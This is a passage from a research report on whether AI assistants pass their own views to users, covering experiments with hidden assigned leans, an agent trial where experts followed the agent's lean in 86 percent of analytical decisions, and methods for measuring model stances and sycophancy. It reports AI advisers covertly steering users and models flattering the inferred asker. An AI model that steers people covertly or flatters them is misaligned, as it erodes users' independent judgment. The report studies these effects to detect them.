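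The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. Cheng and colleagues found that leading models affirm their users more than other people do, so a user accustomed to praise could read its absence as disagreement. But adults may respond differently from children. Bonawitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which four-year-olds changed their answers to repeated questions more often than adults did. The user must also think that the assistant knows better, which is more plausible for a hidden sticker than for a disputed budget, and must be able to detect the assistant's lean, which researchers can check by testing for leakage.

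### Reasons the user supplies

The assistant might ask, "What are the best reasons for moving some of this money to monitoring?" The manager then has to argue for the assistant's view. If those arguments change the manager's mind, that is self-persuasion, which may also have played a part in the autocomplete experiments.

Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues (2020), in *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, tested whether a question can persuade people at a Dutch zoo where squirrel monkeys roam among the visitors. The zoo forbids luring the monkeys, but with no extra signs, 17 percent of visitors did it anyway. Signs giving three arguments for the rule cut the figure to 7 percent, and a single sign asking "Why should you not lure the monkeys?" worked equally well. Combining the question with the arguments was less effective, at 11 percent. In a separate survey, only visitors who had seen the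 question alone rated the rule as clearly more important than the control group did, but their ratings were not reliably higher than those of visitors who had seen the arguments.

The researchers compared similar mornings instead of randomly assigning visitors, so other differences between the mornings may have contributed to the result. The sign also stated the conclusion and asked people to justify it. Socratic feedback could not state a conclusion, but it could ask for reasons on only one side. *Vaccinating to Protect Others*, a study of young adults in Poland, suggests that the questioner can also steer which kind of reasons people come up with.

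*Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, lists three explanations for why people's own reasons persuade them well. People correct less for ideas that seem to be their own, they feel no pressure to resist, and they choose the reasons they find most convincing. *Train to sustain*, an evaluation of a workplace training programme, cites earlier research which found that one or two self-generated arguments could persuade people more than ten supplied ones, but that the advantage faded when people had to produce many.

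People who feel independent may still be open to persuasion. *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* found that self-persuasion worked better on people who had just experienced a high sense of control over events, while direct persuasion by an authority worked better on those who had experienced little control. A manager who would resist a recommendation might therefore be more easily swayed by a question.

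### The case that questions protect independence

All seven channels depend on the assistant foreseeing what a question will do, but the user supplies the answer. If the assistant asks which interpretability result has held up on a large model, the manager may name a good one and become more confident. The expected shift is zero if the manager thinks a good answer is as likely as a poor one, and a good answer would raise confidence as much as a poor one would lower it. More generally, people who reason well cannot expect a question to move them in a particular direction, because they would already have moved.

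The strongest argument against treating selected questions like selected claims is that a question about a weakness can turn up a strength, whereas every consideration in the model above has a fixed sign. The argument fails if the assistant can predict the answers better than the user can. An assistant that has learned the research literature may be able to predict which questions the manager will struggle with, and choose those. Choosing questions this way is still conclusion transfer, even though good teachers do it too.

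Questions can also make a user less confident in both sides without moving them toward the assistant's view. A manager who finds that the case for interpretability rests on small models may next ask what the case for monitoring rests on, and could end up less sure of both. Socrates describes a similar effect in Plato's *Meno*, where he says the boy is better off once he realizes that he does not know the answer.

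Self-persuasion can also work against the assistant's view. Asking the manager "Why do you favour interpretability?" invites the most convincing reasons for the existing plan. Wilson's *Self Persuasion via Self Reflection* reports that people who try to explain why they feel as they do often bring to mind reasons that imply a different attitude, and then adopt that attitude. This can happen without anyone pushing them, so the change need not be toward the questioner's view.

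*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) proposes chatbots that argue with users solely to improve the users' own reasoning. A "Socratic parrot" challenges the user's starting assumptions, while other chatbots in the same conversation take different roles. In one example, it asks someone who wants a new smartphone for their reasons. The user can give excellent reasons, though the question asks for none against buying the phone, and some users will interpret it as doubt.

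Some evidence links questioning to better independent judgment. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) tracked people's ability to spot fake news over four weeks. Their accuracy before getting help was higher where the AI had asked more guided questions (a correlation of 0.46) and lower where it had given away the answer at the start (−0.31). These are only correlations, and people who were already good at the task may have been asked more questions.

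Another result suggests that questions are a weak tool for persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also tested deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out people's own views and experiences before making a case. It persuaded people less than simply instructing the AI to be persuasive. But the AI still argued for a side in those conversations, so they were not Socratic in the sense used here.

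Question and answer has also long had a reputation for fairness. *Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation* explains that the ancient Greeks who practised it thought it served truth better than long speeches did, because each speaker could keep the other in check. How well this works depends on how evenly matched the speakers are. *Boundaries and Bridges*, which applies learning theory to counselling, points out that a Socratic questioner still controls the pace and decides what counts as a valid insight, and that even supposedly nondirective methods cannot remove this imbalance. An assistant that knows more than the user and never tires has the same advantages.

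### What each account predicts

Suppose experimenters randomly assign the assistant's lean and allow the assistant to offer only questions or cruxes. If these formats carry a view, there should be a clear gap between the views of users whose assistants lean different ways. The gap should be largest among people new to the issue, and it should shrink if the assistant has to raise equally strong points on both sides.

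If questioning protects users' independence, the lean gap should be close to zero. Users might still change their minds more often than a control group, or become less certain, but the direction of change would not depend on the lean. If questions mainly prompt people to defend themselves, the result is harder to predict because it depends on whom the assistant challenges. An assistant that presses only the people who disagree with it could strengthen their resistance and produce a negative lean gap.

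Further variations could help separate the channels:

- Giving users a full list of considerations beforehand should reduce the gap if selection causes it.
- Rewriting the questions in neutral words, while keeping their topics, should reduce it if premises and restatements matter.
- Fixing the number of questions in advance would remove any effect of asking until the user gives way.
- Having some users write out their answers while others only read the questions would test self-persuasion, since the gap should be larger among those who write.
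- Telling users, truthfully, that chance determined which side the assistant favours would give them little reason to defer to it.

The average lean gap could be zero even if questions influence individual users. Questions might move newcomers toward the assistant's view while prompting people with firm opinions to defend those opinions, and the two effects could cancel. An experiment would need to measure how much users know and how firmly they hold their view before the feedback begins.

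## Giving the assistant a view by coin flip

A model's own view is hard to experiment with because users may already share it. Suppose a hundred research managers consult an assistant that favours monitoring, and 65 choose monitoring. The assistant may have persuaded them, but most may have favoured monitoring beforehand, or the case for it may be strong enough that they would have chosen it without the assistant.

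A coin flip removes both explanations. Suppose coin flips assign 50 managers to an assistant that leans toward monitoring and 50 to one that leans toward interpretability. The assignment doesn't depend on the managers' opinions, so on average the two groups start with the same mix of views. The merits of monitoring are also the same for both groups. If an hour's thought persuades five more managers in each group to choose monitoring, the difference between the groups doesn't change. So if 35 managers in the first group choose monitoring and 20 in the second, the lean gap is 30 percentage points, and only the assistants' leans or luck can explain it. Luck matters less with more coin flips.

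Comparing assistants with opposite leans also cancels out any effect of merely having an assistant. The later autocomplete experiments could not separate that effect from the effect of the lean.

### What a random lean requires

Both options have to be defensible. If almost everyone rejects one of them, the assistant's lean can have little effect, because people ignore an assistant that favours the bad option and would have chosen the good one anyway. Experimenters can check for this by asking similar people to choose without an assistant and dropping any question on which they nearly all agree.

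Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden objective to promote an inferior option in decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Preferences among the 233 participants shifted toward the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. These shifts show how much damage a hostile adviser can do, but they provide little evidence of how far an honest one moves people between two reasonable options.

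Researchers must hide the instruction from participants, as in the writing experiments, because people who knew about it might discount the assistant's arguments. The instruction should also tell the assistant to argue honestly, without inventing facts, and to concede if the evidence clearly favours the other side. Otherwise the experiment may measure how readily people believe false statements.

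Experimenters then need to check that the model kept to its assigned lean. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) prompted two coding agents with an anti-immigration belief. The average estimate barely changed, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, although human researchers' estimates had shifted in line with their attitudes to immigration. A team that relied on such a prompt to create opposite leans could get two groups of nearly identical assistants, and might conclude that its participants were hard to influence. To guard against this, raters who don't know the assigned lean can read the conversations and judge which side the assistant took.

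If some assistants drifted from their assigned lean, their users should stay in the group the coin flip assigned them to. Assistants may abandon a lean mostly when a user argues well against it. Dropping those conversations would remove the users who were hardest to persuade and make the lean gap look too large.

### The ethics of hiding it

Hiding the assistant's assigned view misleads participants about the help they are getting, and they are unlikely to notice. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, between 76 and 87 percent of participants called the misaligned advisers helpful, so participants depend on the experimenters to protect them.

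As the usual safeguard, the experimenters should debrief participants afterwards by telling them that a coin chose the assistant's side and which side it was, giving them the best case for the other option, and letting them withdraw their data. But a debriefing may not undo the influence. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people about the AI's bias right after the writing task, their attitudes stayed shifted. Fictional decisions are therefore safer. Managers who bring a real budget should be debriefed before they commit any money.

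Experimenters can also tell participants at the start that the assistant may have instructions they can't see, without revealing them. Warnings before the writing task made no measurable difference either, so this disclosure might have little effect on the results.

One defence of the method is that people already use assistants with undisclosed leans and get no debriefing. Another is that a fair coin pushes about as many people one way as the other, so the experiment doesn't move participants as a group. But an individual participant could still make a real decision that they later regret, so the two options should be close in merit.

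Organisations could also give assistants a hidden lean outside research. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) suggests that companies could write their values into the instructions of every AI agent their staff use, and that citizens might one day vote on parts of a government's instructions. People could read the instructions in that proposal. An organisation that kept them secret would be treating its staff as experimenters treat participants, but without telling them about the lean afterwards.

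### The Anthropic trial

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a trial that assigned leans in this way. The researchers wanted to examine the assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. All had passed a test of the subject, and 65 percent had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from KIberblick, a German site about AI.

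Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40 percent of the cooperative's members had signed up for an advisory service, and its board had to decide whether to roll the service out to every farm or discontinue it. The board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3 to 4 percent, but had not said how to measure productivity. Participants had to make four analytical decisions on the way to a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

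- Productivity could mean crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost.
- The comparison could use difference-in-differences, which sets the change on enrolled farms against the change on other farms, or it could compare levels of productivity and adjust for other differences between the farms.
- The estimate could cover only the enrolled farms or the full membership.
- Every farm could count equally, or farms that produced more could count for more.

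Separate coin flips set which option a participant's agent would favour for each decision and for the recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. No participant suspected that anyone had set the agent's position.

### What the leans changed

Participants chose the option their agent favoured in 86 percent of the analytical decisions. If the lean had no effect, the figure would be about 50 percent. Herdagdelen and colleagues also report the result as a gap of 72 percentage points, which follows from the 86 percent. Call the two options A and B. If participants follow the agent 86 percent of the time whichever way it leans, those whose agent favours A choose A 86 percent of the time, and those whose agent favours B choose A 14 percent of the time:

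gap = 0.86 − (1 − 0.86) = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

The options need not be equally popular. If 96 percent followed a lean toward A and 76 percent followed a lean toward B, the average would still be 86 percent and the gap would still be 0.96 − 0.24 = 0.72.

If nobody chooses an option just because the agent opposes it, the agent's lean changed roughly 36 percent of the decisions, although 86 percent matched it. Out of 100 decisions, the participant follows the agent's lean in 72, whichever way it goes. In the other 28, the participant picks the same option regardless of the lean, and the coin matches that option in 14, for 86 matches in total. In about half of the 72, the coin lands on the option the participant would have chosen alone, so the lean changes only the other 36 or so.

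The trial had four planned estimates. The p-value beside each is the probability of a result at least that large if the lean had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
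| Switching from a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The evidence that arguing for a recommendation changed it is weak. With 50 participants and one recommendation each, the estimated 17-point effect is compatible with a true effect of zero or of twice that size.

But the agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly. Each analytical choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 percent. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the leans on the four analytical decisions predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent could therefore do much to determine the conclusion by influencing the assumptions behind it, without arguing for the conclusion itself.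 Crux-based feedback focuses on such assumptions, so an assistant may still be able to influence the conclusion this way when it gives no verdict.

The 53-point result concerns participants who had already taken a side. When the agent disagreed with them, 60 percent switched, which implies that only about 7 percent did when it agreed. The comparison is fair because a coin flip determined whether the agent agreed, even though those who took a side early were not a random subset of participants. It probably rests on few decisions, because the agent stated its side first in about three-quarters of cases.

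Participants gave little sign of recognizing the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed every lean were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

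The 15 percent figure is weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks, because people asked to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for it and may not think to say where those reasons came from. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded participants or they merely went along with it. Experimenters could test this by asking participants to make the same choices for a different cooperative some weeks later, without the agent.

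### How far to trust the numbers

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. If they had looked at those participants' results first, they could have chosen outcome measures to fit them. This hardly weakens the main finding, since whether people chose the agent's option is the obvious thing to measure and the gap is very large. The recommendation result is less secure, because a small change in the analysis could move its p-value of 0.069 in either direction. Repeating the analysis with only the 33 later participants would be a simple check.

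Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports serious errors in method or code in 55 percent of the analyses done without AI and 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. But according to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or working habits. The group is also so small that 55 percent of it is six people. The agent may well have improved the work, but this comparison can't show by how much. It has no bearing on the 72-point gap, which is between analysts who all had an agent.

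The setting probably made participants easier to influence, because they knew the methods but were new to farming, and the data were synthetic. Lasser calls the task relatively low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence when a task matters to them or when the agent's lean conflicts with their own biases. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect, but with only 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between novice and experienced researchers.

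### A benchmark for verdict-style feedback

The agent argued openly for its side but did not disclose why it had one. It gave what this report calls verdict-style feedback, and the trial had no Socratic or crux-based group for comparison. The 72-point gap therefore shows how far a one-sided case can move people on this task. Nobody has tested a Socratic agent on the same decisions, but if one produced an 18-point gap, it would have a quarter of the influence.

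Comparing the 72-point gap with a result from a different task would be misleading, partly because this agent also did the analysis. A participant who accepted its choice of method could carry on, while one who rejected it had to ask for a new analysis. Some of the gap may come from that convenience. An assistant that only asks questions about a finished plan doesn't offer it, so a fair test would provide the same amount of practical help in every format.

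The conversations suggest why a different format might matter. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39 percent of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. They also want decision points to be visible during the work and analysts to state their assumptions deliberately. KIberblick also advises organisations to decide which judgments need a person's independent view and to set aside time for them. Turner would give the agent standing instructions to point out each choice and explain why an analyst might make it differently.

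The trial did not test any of these remedies. Asking for the user's view first may not be enough, since 60 percent of people in the trial who had taken a side still gave it up when the agent disagreed. An agent told to present both sides could also keep a lean, such as by making one case in more detail. Assigning the agent's lean at random would be a good way to test the remedies, because an effective remedy should shrink the gap.

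### Is an assigned lean realistic?

A model instructed to favour one option may push users toward it harder than it would without the instruction. In the earlier comparison of political models, only those with such instructions had a detectable effect.

Herdagdelen and colleagues found that an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Five choices between two options can combine in 32 ways, so an agent choosing at random would produce any particular combination about 3 percent of the time. The model clearly has consistent preferences on these decisions that it could pass on to users, but the 91 percent figure doesn't measure how strongly it would argue for them. An agent might always pick difference-in-differences but mention it only in passing, or describe the alternative fairly first.

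An assigned lean may also be less coherent than a natural one, and therefore weaker. Five independent coin flips will sometimes assign an agent both a preference for methods that produce a high estimate and a recommendation to discontinue the service. The agent's recommendation would then conflict with its own estimate, which may be one reason the lean on the recommendation had only a modest effect. A model's own preferences might fit together better and reinforce each other. The coin will also sometimes assign a side that the model would not have chosen, and the model may argue for that side less well.

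Experimenters can test both parts of the objection. They could compare how often people follow the agent when its assigned lean matches its usual choice and when it doesn't. They could also randomly vary the hidden instruction, from a mild preference to full advocacy, and see whether the gap shrinks as the instruction gets milder. If a mild preference still produced a large gap, the strength of the instruction would matter much less. If the gap nearly vanished, the 72 points would show what an agent can do when instructed to take a side, but would be weak evidence about ordinary use.

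## Detecting a pull toward the view a model already holds

To study ordinary use, researchers have to leave the model uninstructed, measure its latent stance and check whether users move toward it. They should measure the stance before anyone uses the model, because if they infer it later from the direction in which users moved, any movement will look like conclusion transfer.

### Estimating the stance

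Suppose researchers want to know whether a model favours interpretability or monitoring for the manager's budget. They can ask it 100 times, in fresh conversations, and score the answers:

stance = (answers for monitoring − answers for interpretability) / all answers

The score runs from −1 to 1, and answers that favour neither option pull it toward zero.

A model can answer a question consistently for reasons that have little to do with the issue, so repeating the question is not enough to establish the model's view. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six leading models American survey questions. The models usually gave the same answer on every repeat, but many answers changed when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican.

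The wording should therefore vary too. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) used 50 automatic paraphrases of each question. In one example, a small Llama model answered "no" to one version and "yes" to another with roughly the same meaning.

Some versions should reverse the question. A model that agrees that monitoring should get most of the money, and also agrees that interpretability should, is showing a tendency to agree rather than a stance. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to react to politicians' social media posts. One, DictaLM, never opposed any political group in the five countries reported. The order of the options also matters. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) found that it affected the choices of all 18 model configurations that gave enough usable answers to test.

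Forced choices are easy to score, but an assistant's feedback is free text. Chetvergov and colleagues had models respond to the same situations by rating a single response, choosing between two, and answering freely. They ranked the values expressed in each set of answers. The ranking from ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the ranking from choices, but only 0.43 with the ranking from free answers. Part of that drop may come from the software that inferred values from the free text. Even so, a multiple-choice test could be a poor guide to which considerations a model will raise with a user.

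Open answers require a judge whose labels have been checked. Osman and colleagues had a second model label each open reply as supporting, opposing, neutral or uncertain. Human reviewers accepted 31 of 35 labels for direct replies to a post, and 28 of 35 for comments that quoted it.

Researchers can't check a measured stance against a known correct value, so they have to validate it indirectly. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows tests from economists who ask people to value things that have no market price. These tests check whether the answers agree with other measures of the same thing, stay consistent when the question is repeated, and change as theory predicts. For example, a model's preference for monitoring should weaken when the question adds that an interpretability method has just worked on the team's own model.

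Researchers should also measure the model's stance under the instructions it will have in the trial. A model told to act as a Socratic coach may favour different conclusions from one told to pretend to be a voter. The conversation can also change the stance. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), persuasion with relevant facts shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs in up to 72.7 percent of cases. Experimenters could track this by copying a conversation partway through and asking for the model's conclusion in the copy, which the user never sees. The main analysis should still use the stance measured beforehand, because the user's messages can influence any later one.

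### How stable the stances are

A model's broad leanings change less under rewording than its individual answers do. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that smaller models sometimes switched sides on a motion when the prompt changed, while larger ones rarely did. The models' overall leanings stayed the same under every wording. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, 33 models answered policy questions under several wordings. Agreement with their answers under the original wording was about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

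Mixing formats is a harder test. Osman and colleagues used five multiple-choice wordings and two kinds of open reply for each post. They counted a multiple-choice stance as reliable only if at least four of the five wordings agreed and none gave the opposite answer. The model Gemma 3 12B gave a reliable multiple-choice stance on 1,460 of 2,000 posts, but its multiple-choice stance matched both open replies on only 714, or 36 percent of the total.

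Some of these mismatches are not changes of stance. Two reviewers examined 90 responses from cases of disagreement and found three labelling errors and 22 stances that were only weak or qualified. In ten others, the model had responded to a side issue instead of the post's main claim.

Researchers also can't assume that a bigger model will solve the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that larger models handle rewording better but still have trouble with statements whose meaning is reversed. Osman and colleagues found no steady improvement with size in most model families, although the largest model in that comparison had only 14 billion parameters.

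Stability also depends on the topic. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) gave models arguments for and against political propositions, and on some propositions their answers hardly moved. A trial could use only topics like these if the researchers set the selection rule in advance. The results would then apply only to issues where the model has a firm stance.

### When a model declines, hedges or follows the user

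A forced choice can make a model express a stance it otherwise would not. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing abstract values, and they did so 48 to 100 percent of the time.

Suppose a model answers "monitoring" 12 times in 100, "interpretability" 3 times and "depends" 85 times. Its stance score is 0.09. If a forced choice split the answers 80 to 20, the score would be 0.6, making a mild tendency look strong. Researchers should therefore let the model abstain first, then force a choice, and report both scores.

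When a model can abstain, the answers it does give can still be informative. Mahajan and colleagues compared models' abstract preferences with their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could abstain from the abstract comparisons. When models could also abstain from the dilemmas, many did so often enough that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

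A model that refuses to state a position in one format may still state one in another. Several models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* refused to take positions when asked to answer "as an LLM", but would answer as an imaginary voter. If a model declines in every format, researchers should record that it has no measurable stance instead of guessing one. They can keep the topic as a comparison, because any shift in users' views on it is not toward a stance the researchers could detect, though the assistant's choice of questions might still favour a side.

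Following the user is a bigger problem, because the model's stance then differs from user to user. Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models on 500 partisan questions. When the models had no information about the person asking, they were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That range fell to 14 to 43 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85 to 93 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

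Models can make assumptions about who is asking even when the question doesn't say, so leaving out the asker's identity doesn't make the question neutral. When the researchers had the models describe the likely asker, 94 percent of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. In 75 percent of cases, the models also predicted that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. These predictions may not reflect what drives the answers, and a model might treat "as a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one. Either way, a single score can misdescribe the answers a particular user will get.

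Researchers would get a better measurement by asking the budget question as three different managers, one who prefers interpretability, one who prefers monitoring and one who is undecided. Suppose the model recommends monitoring in 30 percent of conversations with the first manager, 90 percent with the second and 60 percent with the third. It then leans slightly toward monitoring and has a strong tendency to follow the manager's stated preference. An analysis that assumed a 60 percent preference for monitoring throughout would be wrong for both managers who state a preference, so researchers should estimate the model's stance separately for each starting position.

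### Why a known stance is weaker evidence than a coin flip

Suppose measurements show that the model clearly favours monitoring, and managers who talk to it finish six points closer to monitoring than managers without an assistant. If the managers were randomly assigned to the two groups, the conversation caused the shift, but the model's stance may not be the reason.

Monitoring might have the better arguments, and then any well-informed discussion would have moved managers the same way. Managers might also feel that monitoring is the more responsible answer to give after a serious conversation. Assigning the model's stance by coin flip would cancel both effects. Here the model has only one stance, so both effects push in the same direction as any influence from the model, and the experiment cannot separate them.

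*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides evidence that the merits of the arguments matter. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six leading models, none of which had instructions to take a side. Most participants discussed policy proposals, and a control group chatted about travel. The researchers compared shifts in opinion on 65 proposals with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question competing experts and talk to each other. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it after the policy chats, too. The travel group showed no such pattern.

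Some of a model's influence may therefore be what people would get from any good discussion. The match was only partial, though, because the deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together and the chats did not.

### Using many topics

One repair is to study many topics and ask whether users move further where the model's stance is stronger. Researchers can fit a line through the results:

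shift = a + b × stance + error

Here *a* is the average shift on topics where the model has no stance, and *b* is the extra shift for each unit of stance. A drift toward "support" on every topic raises *a* but not *b*.

Better arguments could still produce a positive *b*, because a model may lean toward whichever side has them. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding the shift that people show after a balanced discussion without the model. In this invented example, the shifts are in points on a 100-point scale:

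| Topic | Model's stance | Shift after balanced discussion | Shift after talking to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| B | −0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| C | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| D | +1 | +3 | +5 |

The estimate of *b* is 4 points when stance is the only predictor. Adding the shift from the balanced discussion as a second predictor lowers it to 2, because every shift in the last column equals the balanced shift plus twice the stance. The other 2 points, half of the apparent pull, came from arguments that people would have found convincing anyway.

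*DeliberationBench* is close to a template for this analysis, but Hewitt and colleagues used the poll results as their predictor and did not include the models' own stances. Adding those stances would be a natural next step. It would require many topics, because the precision of *b* depends on the number of topics as well as the number of people. *DeliberationBench* had 4,088 participants but only 65 proposals, which fell into 12 related groups. If the models' stances closely matched the poll results, the analysis could not separate their effects.

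### Using models that disagree

The other solution is to keep the topic the same and change the model. If one model favours monitoring and another favours interpretability, researchers can assign managers to them at random. The merits of monitoring and the pressure to sound responsible then cancel out when researchers compare the two groups, as they do with a coin flip.

The models will differ in other ways, such as how much they write or how warm they sound, so one of them might make people more favourable to any proposal. Researchers can balance this out by including topics on which the two models swap sides.

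*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* used this design. The researchers first measured 43 models' positions on each topic, then picked the most conservative-leaning and most liberal-leaning ones. For gun control, they compared models such as Phi 4 and Grok 4.3 with others such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the 1,523 participants considered four policy proposals and was randomly assigned, for each one, to have a three-minute chat with one kind of model or no chat. Uninstructed models moved people toward the models' measured positions by −0.2 percentage points, which is the null result mentioned earlier, while instructions to take a side added 10.6 points.

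This is the best evidence against assuming that a model's measured stance will influence users, but the contrast between the models may have been weak. Across all the issues measured, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. A "conservative" model was often just less liberal than the others. The researchers also measured these positions by asking the models to pretend to be voters, rather than under the instructions used in the chats.

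A model that shows a clear stance on a questionnaire may also show less of it in conversation. In another part of the study, five models answered real users' political questions, and a panel of other models judged 64 to 80 percent of the replies to be neutral. This neutrality could explain the null result, and it would be reassuring if it extended to other kinds of advice.

On many topics, it may be hard to find models that disagree. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences between their six models' effects on users, which might mean that the models held similar stances.

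### Ten minutes with GPT-4o

*The AI's Poker Face* found that an assistant with no assigned stance moved people's views. Its 616 participants in Britain rated feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far) before and after the task. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups had spoken conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, lasting about ten minutes on average. The assistant had no assigned stance in one group, instructions to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough in another, and instructions to maintain that it had gone too far in the third. None of the instructions told it to persuade anyone. The control group only recorded their views aloud.

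A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded the 452 transcripts. It looked for six techniques, including these:

- **Evidence** meant facts, statistics or examples that the user had not mentioned.
- **Questions** counted only if they presupposed a premise and guided the user to confirm it.
- **Reframing** meant changing the meaning or apparent cause of the user's point.

Its codes agreed with a human coder's 92 percent of the time on 19 transcripts set aside for checking. The table shows each shift relative to the control group, with intervals calculated from the standard errors.

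| Assistant's assigned stance | Shift in opinion | 95% interval | Conversations with new evidence | Conversations coded as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | −1.27 to −0.65 | 98% | 87% |
| None | −0.37 | −0.64 to −0.10 | 73% | 98% |
| Too far | +0.38 | +0.14 to +0.62 | 88% | 87% |

Reframing was almost universal, so its presence cannot explain why the shifts differed. The assistant asked leading questions, hedged, and changed the subject more often when it argued that feminism had gone too far than when it argued the opposite. The researchers suggest that the model argued less well for a position that ran against its own tendencies, but they acknowledge that good arguments for that position may also have been scarcer.

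Sycophancy did not predict opinion change, and it did not measurably strengthen people's initial opinions. The estimated effect was −0.05 points, but this is imprecise because so few conversations lacked sycophancy. The interval runs from about −0.54 to +0.44, so the effect could be as large as the shift in the no-stance group. Sycophancy did predict how much users enjoyed the conversation, how closely they felt the assistant agreed with them and how persuasive they found it.

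### Did a neutral conversation transfer the model's view?

Opinions in the control group were very stable, and random assignment means that the conversations caused the −0.37 shift. In the no-stance group, people whose initial opinions were further from "not far enough" also moved more. These findings are good evidence for part of the claim that GPT-4o favoured feminism and passed that view on through neutral conversation, but not for all of it.

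The assistant was neutral only in that nobody had assigned it a side. It introduced new evidence in 73 percent of conversations, and its instructions didn't limit it to asking questions. An assistant that only asked questions would have left the user to supply the facts. The coding also recorded only whether a technique appeared, so a single statistic counted the same as ten minutes of statistics. The result therefore shows the effect of an ordinary discussion with GPT-4o, but provides little evidence about feedback without a verdict.

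The model's view is also uncertain. The researchers inferred it from earlier studies of political bias and from the direction in which the no-stance group moved. Using that movement to infer the view, and then the view to explain the movement, would be circular.

The shifts in the two groups with assigned stances average −0.29, close to the −0.37 in the no-stance group. They differ by 1.34 points, which the assigned stances explain. If the two stances were equally powerful, each moved people by about 0.67 points, and all three assistants also pushed people about 0.3 points toward "not far enough." That shared push could come from GPT-4o's own leaning, from better arguments on one side or from social norms.

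Social norms are a serious possible explanation on this topic, because people may hesitate to say that feminism has gone too far after discussing it with a responsive partner. The control group also spoke aloud, which rules out speaking aloud by itself as the cause, but nobody answered them.

The null result for uninstructed models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* does not rule out a pull toward the model's own view. Those chats were much shorter, and participants could only support or oppose a proposal. A shift of 0.37 on an 11-point scale might change very few such answers.

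OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, so a follow-up would need a current model whose stance researchers had measured in advance. It should include topics on which that stance opposes the prevailing social norm, so that the norm could not explain users moving toward the model. It should also include a condition in which the assistant may only ask questions. If users still moved toward the model's stance without receiving any new facts from it, the evidence that questions can transfer a stance would be much stronger.

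## Turning one view into three kinds of feedback

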